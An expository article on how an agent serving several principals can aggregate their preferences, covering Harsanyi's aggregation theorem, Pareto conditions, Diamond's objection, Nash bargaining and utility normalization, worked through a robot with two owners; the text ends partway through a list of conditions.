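# Aligning one agent with several principals: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and weights that shift with belief

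## Sharing a utility function with one principal and with several

An agent is someone or something that acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organization. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) lists everyday pairs of principal and agent, such as shareholders and their chief executive, a car owner and a mechanic, and a homeowner and an estate agent. Economists speak of a principal–agent problem when the two may want different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) recounts how researchers in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act as people want, borrowed this vocabulary, with a machine as the agent.

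An agent with one principal is aligned when it has the principal's goals or, in the language of decision theory, when the two have the same utility function. But many agents have several principals, and if those principals want different things, this standard no longer has a clear meaning. In a classic 1955 result, the economist John Harsanyi showed that if the principals agree on the probabilities of events, an expected-utility agent that respects their unanimous preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. If their beliefs differ, the agent needs a different rule, which shifts weight toward whoever predicted better.

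### Utility functions and lotteries

Suppose that Alice and Bob own one robot, which can carry out one of three plans today. Under plan X it works for Alice all day, under Y it works for Bob all day, and under Z it divides its time. Half a day of help is worth more than half of a full day to each of them, so their utilities look like this:

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
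| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as "X with probability 0.6, Y with probability 0.4". A plan carried out for certain is also a lottery. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For Alice, a fair coin flip between X and Y has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Her utility for Z is 0.6, so she prefers Z to the flip.

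Alice's utility numbers are derived from her preferences. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Alice must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her comparisons must be transitive. For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on the better and the worse must be exactly as good to her (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not change which of the two she prefers (independence). Alice does not need to calculate anything for this to hold, and neither does the robot, whose "preferences" are just the pattern in its choices.

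The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Most work on serving several principals assumes the theory, though *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops two of the theory's four conditions.

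Alice's preferences do not single out one utility function. They single out a family of them, and the table is enough to show how large the family is. The 0.6 beside plan Z has a meaning in terms of choice: Alice is indifferent between Z and a lottery with probability 0.6 of X and 0.4 of Y. So any function v whose expected value matches her choices must satisfy v(Z) = 0.6 × v(X) + 0.4 × v(Y). The values v(X) and v(Y) are free, as long as v(X) is the larger. Write b for v(Y) and a for the gap v(X) − v(Y). Then v(Z) comes out as 0.6a + b, and for all three plans

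v = a × u₁ + b, with a above 0,

where u₁ is Alice's column in the table. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. With a = 50 and b = 10 her utilities become 60, 10 and 40, and every choice she would make stays the same.

Looser kinds of rescaling can change how lotteries are ranked. Squaring Alice's numbers gives 1, 0 and 0.36, which still puts X first, Z second and Y last. But the coin flip between X and Y is still worth 0.5, so it now beats Z. A robot that used the squared numbers would choose the coin flip over Z, while Alice would choose Z. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, explain that any increasing transformation preserves the ranking of sure outcomes, but only the positive affine ones yield a function whose expectation represents the preferences between lotteries. They also warn, crediting the economist John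 Weymark, that the expected-value form is itself a convenience, because the axioms describe an ordering of lotteries and other ways of numbering that ordering are just as legitimate.

### Alignment with one principal

"Same utility function" here means the same up to a positive affine transformation. The robot, with utility function u₀, is aligned with Alice, whose utility function is u₁, when u₀ = a × u₁ + b for some a > 0. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses this standard, under which principal and agent are perfectly aligned if and only if they have identical preferences over lotteries. The paper treats alignment separately from capability, since an agent can share Alice's utility function and still serve her badly because it is poor at finding good actions.

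Some AI work uses a weaker test. In *ARCANE* (2025), which describes a system that steers AI workers according to stakeholders' preferences, a stand-in utility function is good enough if it ranks outcomes in the same order as the true one. This test works when the system can pick an outcome directly, but fails when it has to choose between gambles, as with the squared numbers above.

An agent can share Alice's utility function without wanting for itself what Alice wants for herself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and can infer a desire for coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The shared utilities have to attach to states of the world, such as "Alice has coffee", which is the same state whoever brings it about.

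Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to repair an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from someone's behaviour the reward function that the behaviour maximizes. That method treats the human as an expert doing a task alone, which rules out teaching. They instead set up a game between a human and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. The equal-utility standard is thus part of the rules of the game. They contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where the agent is a person with their own desires and the principal has to design incentives. In AI, on their account, misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because if designers could write down the right reward function,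 they could program it in. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) draws a similar contrast and treats how to give an agent its goals as the more fundamental question.

All this assumes there is one right reward function to write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of humans with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which studies what happens when a human gives an agent an incomplete version of their own utility function, also leaves combining several people's preferences to future work. Critch and Russell (2017), by contrast, open *Servant of Many Masters* with a question they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: "Whose values should a powerful decision-making machine be built to serve?" They write that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games have only begun to address the case of a single human, or of a team in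 close agreement.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues then extended the assistance game to one robot and any number of humans in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). They observe that the robot cannot in general match everyone's preferences perfectly, and that the game stops being fully cooperative because a human may gain by misleading the robot about what they want. By 2024 the idea that an AI system with several principals should satisfy their aggregate preferences was familiar. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues list it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) as one of four assumptions behind the field's dominant practice. They reject it, along with the idea that alignment with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and would rather align each system with norms that suit its social role.

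### Why no utility function fits both Alice and Bob

Comparing X and Y shows the impossibility that Fickinger and colleagues mention. If the robot shares Alice's utility function, then u₀(X) − u₀(Y) = a, which is positive. If it shares Bob's, then u₀ = c × u₂ + d for some c > 0, where u₂ is Bob's column in the table, and u₀(X) − u₀(Y) = −c, which is negative. The difference can't be both positive and negative, so the robot can't share both utility functions, whatever scales are chosen.

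Alice and Bob rank X and Y in opposite orders, but owners who rank all the plans the same way can also fail to share a utility function. Suppose a third owner, Carol, assigns utilities of 1, 0 and 0.4 to X, Y and Z. She ranks the plans as Alice does, but she prefers the coin flip between X and Y to Z and Alice does not, so no single utility function represents them both.

Sourbut and colleagues also have a score for partial alignment, which quantifies how badly things go for Alice and Bob. They put two utility functions on a standard scale, halve the distance between them and subtract the result from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. They allow some choice of scale, and a simple option is to subtract each function's average over the three plans and divide the result by its Euclidean length. On that scale, a robot with Alice's utilities scores 1 with Alice and less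 than 0.01 with Bob, and no robot that has any preference among the plans can score above about 0.33 with both. But a robot that is indifferent between all three plans scores 0.5 with each of them, so the score is not a good guide to how well a robot would serve the pair.

### What unanimity settles

If the robot cannot agree with both owners on everything, it can at least share the preferences they have in common. This is the Pareto principle, which has several versions, some stronger than others.

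- Pareto indifference: if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.
- Weak Pareto: if every principal strictly prefers one lottery to another, so does the agent.
- Strong Pareto: if every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the agent; and if at least one principal also strictly prefers it, the agent strictly prefers it too.

In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) attributes the Pareto indifference condition to Harsanyi. Weymark worked out what happens to Harsanyi's theorem when weak Pareto replaces Pareto indifference, in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993). Strong Pareto implies both of these conditions. Strong Pareto without its final clause is called semistrong Pareto, the name Pivato uses in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

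In the example the conditions reach some comparisons and miss others:

| Comparison | Alice's utilities | Bob's utilities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z against a fair coin flip between X and Y | 0.6 against 0.5 | 0.6 against 0.5 | Z, by weak or strong Pareto |
| Z against a lottery with 0.6 on X and 0.4 on Y | 0.6 against 0.6 | 0.6 against 0.4 | Z, by strong Pareto only |
| X against Z | 1 against 0.6 | 0 against 0.6 | none |
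| X against Y | 1 against 0 | 0 against 1 | none |

Pareto indifference doesn't constrain the robot here, because no two different lotteries over X, Y and Z leave both owners indifferent. It would if the robot had a fourth plan worth 0.5 to each owner. Both owners would be indifferent between that plan and the coin flip, so the robot would have to be indifferent too.

These conditions are weak. A robot that copied Alice's utilities would satisfy Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, because any preference or indifference the owners share is also Alice's. It would fail strong Pareto, but only when Alice is indifferent and Bob is not, as between Z and the lottery with 0.6 on X. Pareto indifference alone is even weaker. A robot that assigned each plan the negative of the sum of the owners' utilities would satisfy it, but would pick the coin flip over Z even though both owners prefer Z.

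### Policies, priors and Pareto optimality

So far the robot has made a single choice without observing anything first. An agent that observes and acts repeatedly needs a policy, a rule for what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. The robot could check the weather, then carry out X if it is raining and Y if it is dry. To judge that policy, Alice needs a probability of rain. A principal's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before the agent has observed anything. These probabilities are degrees of belief, which is how expected utility theorists often interpret probability, although Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism doesn't require this interpretation. If Alice and Bob both put rain at 0.5, the weather policy is equivalent to the coin flip, and both would prefer Z whatever the weather.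 If their priors differ, the policy is a different lottery for each of them because they assign different probabilities to X and Y.

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. Each principal computes expected utility from their own prior.

Suppose Alice and Bob do share a prior. Then any policy that leaves some chance of both X and Y can be improved for both of them. For example, if a probability of 0.1 is moved from each of those plans to Z, each owner loses 0.1 and gains 0.12. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore all the mixtures of X with Z and of Z with Y, including each of the three plans for certain. A robot that ignored Bob altogether would choose X for certain, so a Pareto-optimal policy can be completely one-sided.

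Within that set, Alice and Bob always disagree. Moving from Z to X raises Alice's utility by 0.4 and lowers Bob's by 0.6, and no form of the Pareto principle helps decide whether the robot should make the move. Comparing 0.4 with 0.6 does not mean anything yet, because multiplying either column of the table by a positive number leaves every preference unchanged.

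## Harsanyi's theorem: why respecting unanimity leads to a weighted sum

The Pareto principle leaves open whether the robot should move from Z to X. Harsanyi's theorem adds the requirement that the robot's preferences between lotteries also meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The robot's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the owners' utility functions, and the weights, one for each owner, determine how the robot resolves every conflict between them. The theorem still doesn't settle the choice between Z and X, which depends on the weights.

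### The theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about a society and its members. For an agent with n principals, the assumptions are:

1. Each principal's preferences over lotteries meet the four conditions, so utility functions u₁, …, uₙ represent them.
2. The agent's preferences over the same lotteries also meet the four conditions, and u₀ represents them.
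3. Pareto indifference holds: the agent is indifferent wherever all the principals are.

Then there are weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant c such that, for every lottery p,

u₀(p) = w₁u₁(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) + c.

The sum of the weighted utilities is called the composite utility. The constant does not affect any choice. Conversely, an agent with a utility function of this form always satisfies Pareto indifference, as Danan et al. note in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

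Each lottery specifies its probabilities, so the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on them. Pitis (2023) applies the theorem to AI agents with several principals in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* and notes that this assumption is easy to miss. One way to meet it is to evaluate every principal's utilities with the agent's own probabilities, though the resulting preferences may differ from the principals' actual ones. A different result, covered later, is needed when principals judge by their own conflicting beliefs.

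The formula has no term for the agent's own preferences. If neither owner cared when the robot charged, but the robot preferred to charge in the afternoon, that preference would violate Pareto indifference. Harsanyi intended this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, quote him as excluding "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

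### Why the utilities add up

It may seem odd that a condition about indifference leads to addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the addition comes from with an example about dividing fruit between two people, and the same argument works for favours. Suppose the robot can do a favour for Alice, a favour for Bob, both or neither, and each owner cares only about their own favour. Compare two lotteries:

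- a fair coin flip between doing both favours and doing neither;
- a fair coin flip between doing only Alice's favour and doing only Bob's.

Alice has an even chance of getting her favour in both lotteries, so she is indifferent between them. So is Bob, and by Pareto indifference the robot must be too. If its utility for doing neither favour is 0, then

½ × u₀(both) = ½ × u₀(Alice's only) + ½ × u₀(Bob's only),

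so u₀(both) is the sum of the other two. The robot can't treat it as a bonus that both owners got something, or as a drawback that only one of them did. A robot that disliked unequal outcomes would prefer the first lottery, which never leaves one owner behind, but neither owner has that preference.

The weights matter when the favours vary in size. As long as Bob is unaffected, the robot must be indifferent whenever Alice is, so its utility for such outcomes is her utility multiplied by a fixed number, her weight, plus a constant.

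A more general proof works without favours that affect one owner at a time. It uses each lottery's profile, the list of expected utilities the lottery gives the principals. For Alice and Bob, X has the profile (1, 0), Y has (0, 1) and Z has (0.6, 0.6). Mixing two lotteries mixes their profiles in the same proportions, so the coin flip between X and Y has the profile (0.5, 0.5). The profiles of all the lotteries over the three plans therefore fill a triangle with X, Y and Z at its corners. With more plans and principals the shape is more complicated, but it is always convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

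We next show that the agent's utility depends only on the profile. If two lotteries have the same profile, every principal is indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference, the agent is too, so u₀ has the same value for both. We can therefore write u₀(p) = F(u₁(p), …, uₙ(p)) for some function F. The rest of the proof does not use Pareto indifference.

Finally, F is linear apart from a constant. Take a lottery p with profile s and a lottery q with profile t, and mix them with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. The mixture has the profile λs + (1 − λ)t. Because the agent maximizes expected utility, its utility for the mixture is λu₀(p) + (1 − λ)u₀(q). So

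F(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λF(s) + (1 − λ)F(t).

On a convex set, any function with this property is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, finish their proof with the same fact. For Alice and Bob, F can be pictured as a height above each point of the triangle. The heights at the three corners fix a plane. Every other point is a mixture of the corners, so its height lies on that plane, which has the equation F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + c.

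Pareto indifference didn't constrain the robot when it had only three plans, because a plane can always pass through three points above the corners, whatever their heights.

### The signs of the weights and when they are unique

The assumptions so far allow negative weights. For example, the robot that valued each plan at the negative of the owners' total utility has weights of −1 and −1. Pitis chooses this weak condition deliberately. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the group might want its agent to do the opposite of what the sociopath prefers, which requires a negative weight.

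Stronger Pareto conditions restrict the signs of the weights. Alice is indifferent between Z and the lottery with 0.6 on X and 0.4 on Y, but Z is worth 0.2 more to Bob, so the robot's utilities for the two options differ by 0.2 × w₂. Under strong Pareto the robot must prefer Z, so w₂ has to be positive. Under semistrong Pareto it only has to find Z at least as good, so w₂ can also be zero, as it is for a robot that copies Alice. In general, according to Pivato, Pareto indifference allows weights of any sign, semistrong Pareto makes them non-negative and strong Pareto makes them positive. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used the indifference condition in his main text and suggested the strong one in a footnote.

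The comparison that fixed the sign of w₂ worked because it affected only Bob. The Independent Prospects condition requires that, for each principal, there is a pair of lotteries where that principal prefers the first to the second and every other principal is indifferent. If the condition holds, the agent's preferences determine the weights, but only up to a common positive factor, because the scale of u₀ is arbitrary.

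Carol, the third owner from the previous section, shows what happens when the condition fails. Her utilities (1, 0 and 0.4) are exactly 1 minus Bob's, so the two of them disagree about every comparison in which either has a preference. No lottery affects Bob and leaves Carol indifferent. If all three own the robot, then

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ = w₁u₁ + (w₂ − w₃)u₂ + w₃,

and only the difference between Bob's weight and Carol's affects what the robot does. A robot with weights of 1, 1 and 1 behaves exactly like one with weights of 1, 5 and 5. Both do whatever Alice wants. We can't tell from such a robot's choices how much weight it gives Carol, even if we observe all of them.

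### The gap in the original proof

Harsanyi's proof relied on Independent Prospects without stating it as an assumption. In effect, he took for granted that for any combination of changes in the principals' utilities, some lottery could produce it, which is false for Alice, Bob and Carol. d'Aspremont and Mongin credit Domotor (1979) and Border (1981) with showing that the theorem holds without the condition. The general proof above doesn't use it either. If the condition fails, the profiles lie in a shape with fewer dimensions than there are principals, like a triangle in three-dimensional space. F is still linear on that shape, but more than one set of weights describes F there.

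So the theorem was true as Harsanyi stated it, although his argument covered only some cases. Independent Prospects is still used as the condition for unique weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin trace this use to Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984) and a 1989 paper by Coulhon and Mongin. Many other proofs and extensions followed. *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020* (Fleurbaey, 2020) describes a 2015 result by Mongin and Pivato as perhaps the strongest version of the theorem then available.

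### The version for policies

Harsanyi's theorem is about an agent with preferences over every lottery. Critch and Russell use a related result, which they also attribute to Harsanyi, about the choice of a single policy, with no assumptions about the agent's preferences. The result assumes that the principals share a prior and that the agent can draw a policy at random at the start, with any probabilities, and follow it to the end. Any Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because the principals share a prior, this is the same as maximizing the expected value of one composite utility function.

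The proof is geometric. We can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility, s₁, on one axis and Bob's, s₂, on the other. Because the agent can mix policies, the points fill a convex polygon. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper-right boundary, since otherwise some other policy would be better for one owner and no worse for the other. We can draw a line through any point on that boundary so that the whole polygon is on one side. The equation of the line is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ = k, where k is a constant, and no policy has a weighted sum above k.

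In the example, let Alice's weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. Then X scores w, Y scores 1 − w, and Z scores 0.6 whatever the weights. Z wins when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, X wins above 0.6 and Y wins below 0.4. At exactly 0.6, X and Z tie, along with every mixture of the two. All these mixtures are Pareto-optimal, but Bob's expected utility ranges from 0 to 0.6 across them. Someone who has settled on a weight of 0.6 for Alice still has to choose among them.

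### What randomizing does

Now suppose half a day of help is worth only 0.45 to each owner. Z scores 0.45 for any weights, but either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so X or Y always scores higher and no weights select Z. This is consistent with the result, because Z is no longer Pareto-optimal when a coin flip between X and Y gives each owner an expected 0.5.

If the robot can't randomize, the result fails. Among X, Y and Z alone, Z is Pareto-optimal, because moving to X hurts Bob and moving to Y hurts Alice. Both owners might well accept Z as a compromise, yet a robot that maximizes a weighted sum would never choose it. The robot can randomize without a coin by using any observation whose probability the owners agree on, as in the weather policy.

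Critch and Russell's "if and only if" lemma allows zero weights, which makes the "if" half slightly too strong. Suppose the robot has another plan, X′, under which it works for Alice all day but picks up Bob's parcel on the way. X′ is worth 1 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. If Alice has all the weight, X and X′ both score 1, so X maximizes the weighted sum. But X′ is better for Bob and no worse for Alice, so X is not Pareto-optimal by the paper's definition. It is only weakly Pareto-optimal, which means no other policy is strictly better for both owners.

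Requiring both weights to be positive solves this, because a change that helps Bob without hurting Alice then always raises the sum. If the set of points is a polygon, this requirement doesn't exclude any Pareto-optimal policy. For example, X′ is the best policy when Alice's weight is 0.9, with a score of 0.93 compared to 0.9 for X. If the boundary were curved, some Pareto-optimal policies at its ends might maximize the sum only when one weight is zero.

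The weights in both results apply to the whole course of events, judged from the start. Pitis gives an example of an agent that goes wrong by applying them afresh each day. The agent gives equal weight to two objectives, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, halved for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, reduced by a tenth for each day of delay. Playing forever scores 1, working forever scores 3, and playing today and then working forever scores 3.2, so the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent redoes the sum with equal weights tomorrow, it gets the same numbers and plays again, and it ends up playing forever. Judged from the first day, the second day's work counts at 0.9 of its value and the second day's play at only half. To stick to its plan, the agent must keep those proportions instead of returning to equal weights.

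### Diamond's objection

Unlike the policy version, the theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged that assumption with a small example. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that Strotz had published the same or a similar example some years earlier.

Suppose the robot can't divide its day, leaving only X and Y, and the owners' weights are equal. The robot can work for Alice for certain or toss a fair coin to decide whom to work for. Both options score 0.5, so it is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

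Different weights won't produce this preference. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the value of the toss is the average of the values of X and Y, so it can't be higher than both. The independence condition rules the preference out. It requires that if the robot is indifferent between X and Y, it remains indifferent when each is mixed equally with X. Mixing X with itself gives X, and mixing Y with X gives the coin toss. The Pareto principle doesn't rule the preference out, since Alice prefers X and Bob prefers the toss. Diamond concluded that expected utility theory shouldn't apply to whoever is judging on society's behalf. The economist Mark Machina later made a similar point about a mother with one present and two children, who would rather draw lots than give it to either child directly.

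Harsanyi had two replies. The first, in a 1975 article, was that someone who chooses for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he describes the main axioms as "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". The economist Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether those axioms are compelling here. Sen seems right, because telling someone who finds the coin toss clearly better that the axioms forbid this preference gives them no new reason to drop it.

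The second reply draws on another of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. Harsanyi held that a "great lottery of life" had already decided, before the coin toss, who would be in Alice's position and who in Bob's. Once we count that lottery, X also gave everyone a fair chance. Mongin and Pivato think one can counter this with an argument by Grant and colleagues (2010) that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not obey the same axioms. The reply is also hard to use for a robot with two named owners, because nobody ever drew lots over who would be Alice, and Bob is asking for an actual draw.

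The philosopher John Broome takes a different approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He counts unfair treatment as a harm to the person who suffers it, and therefore as part of the outcome. "Alice gets the robot after a fair toss" and "Alice gets the robot because nobody considered Bob" are then different outcomes. Suppose the second is worth 1 to Alice and −0.1 to Bob. With equal weights it scores 0.45, while the toss still scores 0.5. The robot now strictly prefers the toss while still maximizing expected utility.

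This is the best of the three replies, but it works only if the robot's list of outcomes includes how each outcome came about. People could also excuse any odd pattern of choice by dividing outcomes finely enough. Broome answers that we should distinguish two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Broome is concerned with what is good for people, whereas the robot follows its owners' preferences, so it can count the unfairness only if one of them minds it. If Bob doesn't care how he lost, the robot is indifferent again.

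In a single choice, the dispute may make no difference to what the robot does. X, Y and the toss tie at equal weights, so the robot can toss the coin to break the tie. The two sides disagree about what it should do when the toss itself lowers utility. Suppose the toss takes a little time and lowers the winner's utility from 1 to 0.99. Someone who strictly prefers the toss should accept a small enough loss of this kind, but a robot that maximizes the equally weighted sum would give the day to Alice or Bob directly.

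### What a non-linear rule costs

Designers who want their agent to care about fairness or equality have to either redescribe the outcomes or give up one of the theorem's assumptions. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, discusses "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a proposal for a powerful AI that acts for humanity as a whole. The post recommends keeping the assumptions and dropping any addition to such an AI's utility function that conflicts with them.

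To see what the alternatives cost, suppose the robot adds up the square roots of the owners' utilities. This favours whoever has less, because a square root rises quickly near zero and more slowly later. The robot can take the roots in each outcome and then average over the chances, or it can work out each owner's expected utility first and take the roots of those. With Z worth 0.45 to each owner, the scores are:

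| Option | Roots in each outcome, then averaged | Roots of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip between X and Y | 1 | 1.41 |
| Z | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The first method gives an agent that maximizes expected utility but picks Z, although both owners prefer the coin flip. Mongin and Pivato have a similar case in which both options involve a coin toss. In the first, the toss decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9, so each expects 45. In the second, the amounts are 64 and 25, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first option, but the sum of the square roots is 12 for the first and 13 for the second. One defense of the robot's choice is that it avoids a very unequal outcome. But the method doesn't even capture Diamond's preference, since it gives X and the coin flip the same score.

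The second method does capture it and also respects unanimity, but it gives up expected utility. Suppose the coin favours Alice. The robot can now carry out X, which scores 1, or toss again, which scores 1.41. If it applies its rule afresh after each toss, it will keep tossing and never help anyone. To avoid this, it has to remember that it has already held a fair toss and treat the result as binding.

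The conflict remains even if we replace independence with a weaker condition, statewise dominance. In the form that covers indifference, this condition requires an agent to be indifferent between two options if it is indifferent between their results in every possible case. When the coin lands heads, X and the toss both give Alice the robot. When it lands tails, X gives it to Alice and the toss gives it to Bob. An agent that treats the owners symmetrically is indifferent between those results too, so it must be indifferent between X and the toss. Mongin and Pivato conclude that the example is a problem for egalitarians themselves, because equal chances and equal outcomes are different goals that can conflict.

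Bargaining theory often uses rules that start from expected utilities. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. A robot that follows it chooses a Pareto-optimal policy, so by the policy version of the theorem its choice also maximizes some weighted sum. But the weights depend on which plans are available. Suppose that without an agreement both owners get 0. If the robot has only X and Y, the product is largest when it flips a fair coin between them, and the weights that select this policy are equal. Now add a plan V that is worth 0.9 to Alice and 0.4 to Bob. The product is then largest when the robot carries out V with probability 5/6 and Y otherwise, which gives Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.5. The only weights that select this mixture are 0.4 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob.

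The new plan thus changed the rate at which the robot trades Alice's utility against Bob's. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue more generally that no preference meeting the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions can produce the Nash solution. A robot that follows the Nash solution can serve both owners well in each choice, but no single utility function describes its goal.

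## Choosing the weights and the scale of each principal's utility

Harsanyi's theorem assumes an agent that already has preferences over every lottery and shows that some set of weights describes those preferences. Someone still designing the robot has to pick the weights, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

More general versions of the theorem don't help us choose the weights either. Kurata and Nakamura, in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), study principals who can't always compare two lotteries, for example because they haven't decided how much half a day of help is worth. Each principal has a set of utility functions instead of one, and so does the agent. The agent must not find one lottery at least as good as another unless some principal does. If this condition holds and everyone agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, then however we pick one function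 from each principal's set, the agent's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions. But the result only shows that suitable weights exist, and they may change from one pick to the next.

### Weights and units

With equal weights, the robot chooses Z, which has a total of 1.2, compared with 1 each for X and Y. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 3 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for X, 3 for Y and 2.4 for Z, so the robot chooses Y and works for Bob all day. An instruction to use equal weights is therefore incomplete until someone has chosen a scale for each owner's utility.

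We can avoid this by changing the weight along with the scale. If Bob's numbers triple and his weight falls to a third, their product is unchanged and so is the robot's choice. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* treats Harsanyi's weights as dimensional constants, which are numbers that carry units, like a price per kilogram, and argues that his conclusion then requires no comparison of one person's well-being with another's. This makes sense of the formula, but the designer still has to decide how much of a loss to Alice the robot should accept in order to help Bob.

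The designer can state that decision without units, for example by requiring the robot to be indifferent between X and Y. This makes the weights equal in the original table and makes Alice's weight three times Bob's after the tripling. The robot chooses Z in both cases.

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) shows how much the scale of each person's utility can affect what an agent does. If Cookie Monster's utility rises by "a bazillion" with every cookie, a robot that maximizes total utility will devote nearly all its resources to cookies. Rules that help the worst-off person have the opposite problem. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything, so that his utility never rises above a bazillionth, the robot will devote nearly all its resources to Oscar. Both results depend on the scale of a utility function, which preferences between lotteries cannot determine.

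### Scaling every utility to the range 0 to 1

The simplest repair is to give everyone the same range. For each principal, subtract the utility of the worst option and divide by the gap between the best and the worst:

ûᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

The agent then maximizes the sum of these rescaled utilities, a rule called relative utilitarianism. This is the same as weighting each principal's original numbers by 1 divided by their range. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 3 has no effect, because it also triples his range. Range voting applies the same principle by having each voter score every candidate between 0 and 1 and electing the candidate with the highest total.

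*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* describes adding utilities after some normalization of this kind as the most straightforward way to combine people's preferences. According to the post, people who object usually have utility monsters in mind. But a utility monster can't dominate on a 0 to 1 scale, because the difference between its best and worst outcomes is 1, the same as for everyone else.

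Giving each principal's utility the same range is also a weakness. If the robot's help decides whether Alice has a tidy desk and whether Bob gets to hospital, each difference counts as 1.

A second weakness is that the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose Alice gives the robot a hammer, which makes possible a new plan V (unrelated to the V in the previous section), in which the robot spends the day smashing Bob's crockery. V is worth 0 to Alice, who gets no help, and −1 to Bob.

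| Plan | Alice | Bob | Bob, rescaled | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| V | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Bob's range has doubled, so his weight has halved and the robot's choice moves from Z to X. Alice gets the whole day because she bought a hammer, even though the robot never carries out V. If the robot could also smash Alice's crockery, lowering her utility by 1 and leaving Bob's unchanged, both ranges would be 2 and the choice would return to Z.

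Peitler and Schlag think some dependence on context is justified. They borrow an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we rescale using only these two options, x wins by four to one, because one toy counts as much as a life. If we also consider outcomes in which each of the other children dies, a toy is a tiny part of each child's utility range, and y wins.

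They then ask which rules are possible at all. The agent should meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and strong Pareto, and it should treat the principals anonymously, so that swapping two people's preferences makes no difference. Two further conditions, which they trace to the economist Kenneth Arrow, limit the information it may use:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: preferences about options outside the current menu don't affect the ranking.
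- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest.

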